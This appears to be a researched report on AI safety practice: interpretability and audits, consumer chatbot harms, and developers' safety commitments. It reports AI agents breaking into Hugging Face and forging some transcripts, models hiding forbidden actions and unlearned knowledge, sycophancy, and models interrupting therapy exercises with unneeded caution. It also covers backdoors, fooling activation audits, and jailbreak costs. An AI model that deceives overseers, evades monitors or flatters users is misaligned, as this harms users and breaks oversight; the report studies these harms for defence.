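Neel Nanda told interviewer Robert Wiblin that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes a passage saying that models are too complex for "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability."

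Anthropic's team announced its own change a year later. Lindsey gives two practical reasons. First, Claude and other systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Second, newer models do more of their work without writing it down, which makes a monitor that reads their reasoning less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

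| | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No longer the main aim | Reverse-engineering a model almost completely | Explaining a model fully by breaking it into understandable parts |
| Kept | Probes, steering, and sparse autoencoders for discovering the unexpected | Basic research on how models think and how training carries over |
| Main work now | Safety problems where researchers can measure success | Catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't write about, and tracing its causes |

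Nanda's team says ambitious reverse-engineering might still succeed with time and investment. Anthropic's researchers were still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in June 2026, according to the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

Critics think practical targets could crowd out more important discoveries. One reader replied to Nanda's team that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only plans likely to produce results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that natural language autoencoders provide neither understanding nor reliable monitoring, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. This objection describes their weaknesses fairly but overlooks the faulty training data. A tool that is often wrong can still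 be useful when researchers can check its suggestions another way.

Anthropic's 2027 goal for interpretability, set by Amodei, is to detect most problems, so both teams' move from complete explanation towards detection doesn't in itself mean that Anthropic will miss it. But with the year about to begin, Anthropic is not close. Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text now underlie monitors that run on real use, but that they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nobody has a full list of a model's problems, so nobody could tell whether a tool had found most of them. A narrower goal, such as detecting most cases of a few well-studied problems, looks achievable sooner.

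### New hope for individual neurons

Just before Anthropic's announcement, some researchers had become more optimistic about understanding models in detail. They study neurons, the small units inside a network that each respond to only certain inputs. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders largely because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cats and cars.

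Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread such examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a story in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. Cammarata thinks neurons usually start with one meaning and develop related ones. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

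In the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons in an older model by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak responses the researcher includes.

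*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone might know what every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them combine to produce a refusal or a lie.

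Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested in November whether individual neurons are useful for safety work. An active neuron adds a fixed pattern to the model's running computation, so researchers can use it both as a detector and to steer the model, without training anything or labeling examples. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions, and the words that the Jacobian lens associated with them.

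In tests, neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by retraining it, because the auditor could compare each neuron before and after the retraining.

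Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had retrained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model like this could pass a test of its hacking knowledge before release and still contain that knowledge. This matters most if the developer publishes the weights, because an attacker can then look for a way to recover the knowledge. All these experiments used open-weight models, and in the audits the researchers already knew what was hidden. Finding an unknown fault in a leading commercial model would be a harder test.

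### What a consumer needs to have explained

Explainability aims to give people an understandable reason for a single decision, such as why a bank's chatbot refused a customer a credit card. A list of active neurons would be of little use to her. The easiest way to provide a reason is to have the model explain itself, but the reason it gives may not match what produced the decision.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Goodfire cites this study alongside a more optimistic one from METR, in which Von Arx and Deng found that written reasoning was much more informative when a hint was too complicated for the model to use without working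 through it in writing. A customer-service decision may be simple enough that the model doesn't need to write down what influenced it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, while the standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activation and steered the model with the difference. This made it give odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the unmentioned reward affected the choice. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

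A model's written working sometimes contradicts its answer. In another case from the same audit, Opus 4.6 repeatedly answered 48 although its own calculations kept producing 24. A user who read only the calculations could not have told where 48 came from. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised wrong answers from its training data.

The bank shouldn't rely on the chatbot's account of its own refusal. Suppose the chatbot tells the customer that her income is too low. The bank can test this without seeing any activations by submitting the same application with a higher income, several times in case the answers vary. If the chatbot still refuses, income was not the deciding reason. If it accepts her after the bank changes only her postcode, the bank has found an influence that the chatbot left out, and possibly an unlawful one.

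The customer needs to know less than an auditor does, but what she hears has to be correct:

- which facts about her the bank used, so that she can correct a mistake
- which of them led to the refusal, and what change would have led to a different result
- who can review the decision, and how to ask for a review

American lenders must already give applicants the main reasons for a refusal if they ask. A bank could meet that duty more safely by using an AI model only to read documents and applying a written rule to make the decision. The reason the bank gives would then be the actual reason, as long as the model had read the applicant's payslip correctly. The bank would lose some of the model's flexibility, but a customer can challenge a rule more easily than a calculation involving billions of numbers.

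### What an audit can support

An audit found the mistranslated training data behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. Anyone with access to the data can read it, so the evidence doesn't depend on trusting the autoencoder. Audits can also check tests. Sonnet 4.5 had a reassuring score of 0% on one test, but steering raised the rate to roughly 8%, so the developer learned that the test alone was not enough.

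Audits can also help explain an incident if investigators can still run the model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody appears to have examined their activations. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

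The investigators therefore relied mostly on what the agents had written, which some of them had tried to alter. METR judged that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Activations recorded at the time would have provided evidence other than the agents' writing, but they might not have resolved much, because current tools struggle with long tasks carried out by many agents. Monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have been simpler. OpenAI said the monitor it now uses for this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on those agents.

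An audit that finds nothing supports a much weaker conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden motive, and uses an auditor that finds such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive falls only to 8.6%. Ten independent audits without a finding would lower it to about 2%. These figures hold only if the auditor is as good at finding real motives as planted ones, which nobody has shown.

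A particular tool may be unable to find some faults, however often the developer uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a certain phrase or signal. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words, and a natural language autoencoder might then miss it even if another method could find it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. No combination of these tools can therefore certify that a model has no faults.

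A developer could also make its audits less reliable by training on their results. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach worries about rewarding a model whenever its decoded activations look harmless. The model might learn to produce harmless-looking activations while behaving as before, and the next audit would find nothing. A developer can correct a fault that an audit finds, for example by removing mistranslated training data, but it should keep the audit's scores out of training.

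## How quickly are harms in consumer products found and fixed?

When a fault gets past a developer's tests and audits, the damage depends on how long the fault lasts and how many people encounter it. The table gives the timing of four well-known cases. "Correction" here means the first change intended to fix the problem, whether or not it worked.

| Case | Release | First warning | First correction | People exposed | Would a practical test before release have caught it? |
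|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Before release, from OpenAI's own testers | 27 April 2025 | Up to 500 million a week | Yes |
| Minors on Character.AI | 2022 | By October 2024 | October 2024; open-ended chat closed to minors in November 2025 | Perhaps 2 million minors a month | Sexual content, yes; dependence, probably not |
| AI toys | On sale by 2025 | 13 November 2025 | About 14 November 2025 for Kumma; December 2026 for most toys on Amazon | Unknown, but one maker claims over 700,000 sales | Yes |
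| Distressed or dependent ChatGPT users | November 2022 | By March 2025 | August 2025 | Over a million a week with signs of suicidal planning | Partly |

The exposure column counts people who could have met the fault. Nobody knows how many of them it harmed.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. When a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

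OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the likely cause. OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as being correct, safe and helpful. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people often like replies that agree with them. This reward and some other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

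The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

OpenAI watched how people used the update over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattery was therefore at its worst for about three days and ended after about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though many of them would not have asked for advice that flattery would make worse.

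A suitable test would have taken little work. Suppose OpenAI had written 200 messages from people with bad plans or false beliefs and sent them to both versions. If the old version had endorsed the plan or belief in 10% of cases and the new one in 30%, the difference would have been far too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests. It also promised to try some updates on volunteers first, and to treat personality and honesty problems as possible reasons to block a release even when its metrics look good. Outsiders can't easily check the promise about blocking releases. OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 in 2026, but poor test results justified that decision. A harder test of the promise would be a model with excellent scores that a few experienced testers disliked.

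### Minors on Character.AI

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters, many of them created by users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing according to which the platform was active for four years, so it opened in about 2022.

In February 2024 a 14-year-old Character.AI user died by suicide. A lawsuit filed that October alleged that his AI companion had cultivated dependence and ignored his suicidal thoughts (Williams and Scurrell, *The Watchtower Imperative*, 2026). The parents of two other children also sued, alleging that the company's chatbots had groomed the children and exposed them to sexual and violent material (SiliconANGLE, *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens from speaking*, 2025).

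Character.AI announced some safety measures as soon as the first lawsuit became public, including a message that directs users to a suicide helpline. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company took another year to announce an end to open-ended chat for under-18s. It limited them to two hours a day at first. The full restriction began on 25 November 2025, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. That was 13 months after the lawsuit and 21 months after the boy's death.

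Even then, minors could use other parts of the platform. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that a feature called Stories let minors set up explicit and romantic scenarios between characters.

The company said in 2025 that it had about 20 million monthly users, of whom fewer than 10% gave an age under 18. That suggests up to two million minors a month, or more if many lied about their age.

A tester posing as a 13-year-old could have found sexual role-play before Character.AI opened its platform. Because users kept creating new characters, the company would have had to repeat the test continually. The test would probably not have found dependence. K-12 Dive reports that when the company closed open-ended chat to minors, it mentioned questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

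Character.AI and Google, which had funded it, agreed in January 2026 to settle with the families (Fortune, 2026), so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny also cites high costs. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to prevent slow harms, but these suits came two years after the platform opened, and a bankrupt company may have little money left to compensate the people it harmed.

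### Toys that failed two years in a row

The US PIRG Education Fund tested four AI toys for a report published on 13 November 2025. Some told testers where to find knives or matches, and one discussed sexual topics at length and introduced new ones by itself. Murray and colleagues report that two of the toys sometimes discouraged a tester from leaving when the tester said it was time to go.

The toy companies responded very differently. OpenAI cut off FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, a day after PIRG's report, and FoloToy temporarily paused sales (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). When PIRG tested Kumma again in 2026, it ended inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

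In December 2025 PIRG reported that a harmless conversation about children's films with Alilo's plastic bunny, sold for children as young as three, could drift to sexual fetishes within 20 minutes. Alilo said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". Daily Voice reports that a year later the bunny still gave explicit answers, and that another toy, the GoLabs AI Panda, gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. The filters on both toys weakened as the conversations went on.

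By 3 December 2026, more than a year after PIRG's first warning, Amazon had removed AI toys from Miko, Curio, Alilo and at least five other brands. It had told campaigners only that sellers had to follow the law, but it changed its position within ten days. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports Amazon saying that brands selling AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements". eBay had not followed, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*.

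Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that a few toys had slipped through and that it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future. Amazon could approve the bunny again if it accepts a toymaker's assurance or asks the toy ten questions about knives. Talking with the toy for an hour would be a much better test.

Nobody publishes how many children own these toys. Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 units, according to a magazine article reposted by traeai, and a search for "AI toys" on Amazon in March 2026 gave over 2,000 results, Senator Duckworth's office found. (Many of those results may be duplicates or toys without a chatbot.)

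This was the easiest of the four cases to prevent. PIRG found the faults by buying the toys and talking to them, and any toymaker could do the same kind of testing before launch. PIRG's R.J. Cross says in a statement published by Fairplay that companies "could have easily spotted" many of the faults if they had looked harder.

### Chatbots as a source of mental health support

Many people also turn to ordinary chatbots when they are lonely or distressed. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which people who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and dependence. Between August and October, OpenAI added break reminders and parental controls, and retrained its model on conversations with distressed people.

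In August the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product was responsible, Fortune reports. The company acknowledged the same month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update, so the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the update, was not necessarily safe for someone in his position.

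In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so those rates meant 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third. At the same rates, the 1.2 billion users it had in November 2026 would include 1.8 million people in each of the first two groups and 840,000 in the third.

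These people were not necessarily harmed, and ChatGPT may have helped many of them. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's detection method wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary users, the error would add about 800,000 people to an estimate.

Corrections can also cause problems. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on exercises from two established treatments. One was prolonged exposure, in which a patient with post-traumatic stress describes a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress instead of avoiding it. The therapist has to let the exercise continue while the patient is upset. The models tended to interrupt with calming techniques, false reassurance or crisis helplines, roughly as their safety training had taught them.

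All four models scored at least about 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. But in the most severe of the 250 scenarios, three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for whether the reply was appropriate as therapy. A developer that measured only how well the models acknowledged feelings would have thought the models were doing well. In the other treatment, which teaches patients to question distorted thoughts, one model completed the exercise 92% of the time, but this fell to 71% when the scenarios became more severe.

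Three AI models scored the replies, and no patients took part, so the study doesn't establish how often such replies make people worse. It is also unclear whether a general chatbot should behave like a therapist running this exercise. For someone alone at night, offering a helpline number may be the less harmful mistake. A clinic's app and ChatGPT therefore need different tests, even if they run on the same model.

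Evidence that mental health chatbots work is also thin. Suhas BN and colleagues cite a review that found rigorous tests of effectiveness for only 16% of those built on language models, compared with 50% of older ones that follow fixed rules. They also cite an analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, which found small improvements in depression and anxiety but no substantial effect three months later. A more recent trial of 210 people found that a purpose-built chatbot, Therabot, significantly reduced symptoms. Keeping all these chatbots off the market could therefore deprive some people of help.

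A practical test could have caught part of the problem with ChatGPT. Another study cited by Suhas BN and colleagues tested 27 models in 50,000 multi-turn conversations in which the user tried to get unsafe medical answers. The median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5. Developers can run such tests before release, but these tests reveal little about how months of use affect a lonely person.

### Tests that assume an adult

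Most safety benchmarks assume an adult user, according to *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026). Kong tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's filter for unsafe requests, on 65 harmful and 65 harmless requests that a student might make. The filters caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful ones. However, 37 of the 65 harmful requests were about cheating, such as asking for exam answers, and missing those is much less serious than missing a question about knives. The result mainly suggests that a toymaker can't assume a general filter will recognise what is unsuitable for children.

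Williams and Scurrell blame part of the problem on who does the testing. Most red-teamers are adult technical professionals, who can recognise manipulation that a child would mistake for friendly conversation. Williams and Scurrell want child psychologists on the panels that test products for children, and specialists in ageing on those that test products for older people.

Existing toy safety standards deal with hazards such as lead and small parts rather than what a toy says, so a plush toy can meet them all and still explain how to light a match. After PIRG's 2025 report, the Toy Association pointed to these mandatory standards and to rigorous compliance testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*.

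Testers can check what a toy says without involving children, and it would be wrong to expose children to the failures the test looks for. Adults or simulated children can hold long conversations with the toy that begin with ordinary subjects, drift towards risky ones and return to the risky ones after the toy has refused to discuss them. Toymakers can change the model behind a toy after selling it, and they should repeat the test whenever they do.

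Other faults appear only when children play with the toys. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) describes a year-long University of Cambridge study of children under five with AI toys. The researchers found that the toys could support language development but often did poorly at pretend play, misunderstood children and reacted inappropriately to their emotions. A list of forbidden words won't catch a toy that cheerfully suggests a game when a child says she is sad. To find such faults, a toymaker would need trained observers and a small group of families.

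### Harms that build up over months

Suppose a teenager talks to a companion chatbot every evening for six months. The chatbot is always kind, avoids sexual content and says it enjoyed the conversation. A tester who read any one of these conversations could reasonably pass it. By the end of the six months, the teenager may have stopped seeing two friends and be sleeping an hour less a night, but neither change appears in the conversations.

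A short test can find behaviour that is likely to encourage dependence, so Williams and Scurrell go a little too far when they argue that content tests before release cannot detect such harms even in principle. PIRG noticed within single sessions that two toys discouraged testers from leaving. Testers could also check whether a chatbot supports a user's plan to see friends. Researchers can also simulate vulnerable users. In one experiment cited by Suhas BN and colleagues, simulated users scored worse on psychological questionnaires after 34.4% of interactions with popular character chatbots. These methods can identify a suspicious product, but a simulation cannot measure whether real teenagers lose friends because of it.

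To find out whether a product makes real people more dependent or isolated, researchers need to follow them for months. Such a study needs several things that an ordinary test does not:

- A fair comparison, which means assigning volunteers at random to different versions, for example one with a daily time limit and one without.
- Measurements from outside the chat, such as sleep, time with friends and standard loneliness questionnaires, taken before the study starts and at intervals afterwards.
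- Enough people to detect a small change after some have dropped out.
- Someone independent who can see the results early and stop the study if participants are getting worse.

The trial by OpenAI and MIT met part of this standard. It followed 981 people for four weeks and randomly assigned them to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more. Four weeks is also a short time for someone's friendships to change.

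Longer studies lose participants. Anthropic surveyed 2,000 Claude users and reached 624 of them again six months later, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. On average, those 624 users rated their own capability 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale than they had before, and those aged 18 to 24 rated theirs 0.27 points lower. But people who answered the second survey may differ from those who didn't, and without a similar group who used Claude less, nobody can say whether Claude caused the change.

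As a rough rule, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between them. A difference of 0.1 is small for one person but important across a billion, and detecting it takes about 1,600 people per group. If only 31% of recruits stayed, as in Anthropic's survey, researchers would have to recruit about 5,100 per group, or more than 10,000 in all. Even that study would probably miss a severe harm that affects one user in 100,000.

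The model may also change before the study ends. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying features that last longer than one version, such as memory, a romantic persona or the absence of a time limit. A finding that time limits reduce dependence would probably still be useful after the next update.

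### Who keeps watching after release

Studies done before release will miss rare harms, so someone has to keep looking for them afterwards. Williams and Scurrell report that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitor the AI they have deployed for accuracy, misuse and changes in performance. They also report that only 9% of medical AI tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release.

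The figures for organisations come from Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, which covers organisations in general. Many of these may use AI only for internal work, so the figures don't measure the rate among makers of consumer products. Still, many toymakers are small firms, so the low figure for small firms is concerning.

Williams and Scurrell took the medical figure from a 2026 paper by Dolin and colleagues that argues for making such monitoring standard. The figure covers companies' monitoring plans, so it could overstate or understate how much monitoring they actually do. The two 9% figures match only by coincidence.

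Williams and Scurrell report that Stanford's AI Index recorded 149 reported incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These counts are another imperfect guide because they are not adjusted for the growth in use, and better reporting could also have raised them.

A company that monitors its product can still miss a harm if it looks only at averages. Suppose 2% of an app's users are teenagers, and all users spend the same amount of time in the app. If the teenagers' time doubles while everyone else's stays the same, the overall average rises by just 2%. Williams and Scurrell therefore want companies to compare each age group with its own past behaviour. A long session that might be normal for an adult at work might be a warning sign for a 14-year-old.

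Monitoring toys conflicts with privacy. To discover that a toy bear has started talking about knives, a toymaker must keep some record of what it says, and perhaps of what the child says. PIRG objects that some toys listen whenever they are on, and warns that criminals could use recordings to copy a child's voice. A toymaker could reduce the risk by checking the toy's replies automatically, keeping only those that break its rules, and deleting the child's recordings.

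### What the cases mean for waiting and gradual release

The GPT-4o update and the toys support the argument for delaying release until products are adequately tested, since a few days' work would probably have found both faults. But OpenAI did test the update, and another month of the same tests would have produced the same good scores. A delay would have helped only if someone had used it to test for flattery.

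California will soon ban sales of AI toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. That is long enough to run several studies of how the toys affect children. If nobody funds them, parents and lawmakers may learn little more about those effects before the ban ends.

Supporters of gradual release can also point to the GPT-4o update. OpenAI noticed the fault and withdrew the model within days, because the harm was visible and the company could reverse the change for everyone at once. But OpenAI had not caught the fault in the small trial before the full release. Users liked the flattering model, so a larger trial with the same measurements might only have made OpenAI more confident. A developer that releases in steps has to decide before it starts what harm would look like in its data.

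Character.AI is a much weaker example in favor of gradual release. The platform was open for about three years before the company barred minors from open-ended chat, and the first major public warning came from a bereaved family. With toys, the speed of a correction depended on who controlled the product. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy in a day, but it could not repair Alilo's bunny or remove it from Amazon.

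These four cases can't show how long it typically takes to find or fix a harm, because known cases are not a random sample. Williams and Scurrell warn that incident records over-represent severe cases from large organisations in rich Western countries. Kong found that extreme cases were also over-represented among 90 reported incidents involving children. Faults that a company catches before release rarely become news, which makes testing look less effective than it is.

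Unnoticed harms are also missing, and slow harms are the most likely to go unnoticed. If talking toys change how three-year-olds later make friends, the evidence may not appear until those children are teenagers.

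## What developers could commit to before release

No developer can honestly promise that a chatbot with a billion users will never hurt anyone. It can promise to run particular tests, publish the results and act on them in a stated way. Such a promise is reasonable, and useful to a parent or a school, if it meets four criteria:

- Outsiders can check whether the developer kept it. Nobody can check "we take child safety seriously", but anyone can check whether a company published its test results on the day of release.
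- The developer can keep it alone, without waiting for its rivals or a government.
- Its cost fits the risk. A month's delay is reasonable for a model that can attack computer networks, but not for an update that corrects its spelling.
- It doesn't assume unsolved science. A developer can promise to look for hidden motives in a model, but not to find them all.

### What the law already requires

A promise to obey the law adds little, so it helps to know what the law already requires. Its main requirements apply to developers of the most powerful models.

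The European Union's AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. They must also normally let outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The code sets deadlines for a first report of an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

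California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

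Some of these duties began as promises by developers. Anthropic says voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped inform the laws in California, New York and Europe.

The laws deal mainly with catastrophes, though. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The company's own safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A toy bear that tells a child where to find matches falls below both thresholds. California's separate law on companion chatbots comes closer to everyday harm. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to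 take a break at least every three hours. For most other consumer harms, parents and schools still depend on what companies choose to promise.

### How earlier promises have fared

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model whose risk it couldn't keep below that level. Publication, the easiest part of the promise to check, was due by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published policies that year, so at least eight of the twenty had not published one.

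Anthropic kept its early promises fairly well. In 2024 it reviewed the first year of its policy and admitted to a few small shortfalls, such as finishing one round of evaluations three days late. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, as its policy required.

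Anthropic has since weakened its main promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow alone. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic must catch up with them. Anthropic judges whether either condition holds, and the first may never apply because several leading companies are close in capability.

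In return, Anthropic promised more information. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and reports publicly on its progress towards its safety goals. But the policy requires outside review of a risk report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review.

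Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, cited the rewrite as one sign that Anthropic was putting competition ahead of safety. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility and had made costly choices for safety, such as delaying Mythos. GovAI thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

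OpenAI loosened its promises earlier. It used to rule out releasing any model it judged above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was better organised but "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

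OpenAI had to apply that framework to GPT-6 Astra. If a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that Astra might have reached that level. It kept many of Astra's training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules, but let jobs that already met them go ahead. It released the model less than four weeks later. OpenAI kept its promise only if it had specified good enough safeguards before work continued, and the framework gives outsiders no way to find out. The promise also depends on the staff who apply it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes.

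The newest pledge, the Paris Call, is vaguer still. Developers that signed it on 9 November 2026 agreed to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Their most specific commitment was to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which an evaluator could check by watching a drill. On incidents, they agreed only to recognise the value of better reporting and to explore whether a way of cooperating would help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google and Meta did not, and that there are no shared risk limits.

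In July 2026 FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI found no general method that cost less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300. FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that other developers already use, so a company would find it hard to argue that the standard is impossible to meet. But the standard covers deliberate misuse, so a model could meet it and still flatter a user into a bad decision.

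### Eight possible commitments

The table applies the four criteria to eight things a developer could promise.

| Commitment | Can outsiders check it? | Can one developer keep it alone? | Does the cost fit the risk? | Does it avoid unsolved science? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish results with and without safeguards | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give external evaluators a minimum period and adequate access | Yes, if both sides publish dates | Yes, if evaluators are free | For major new models | Yes |
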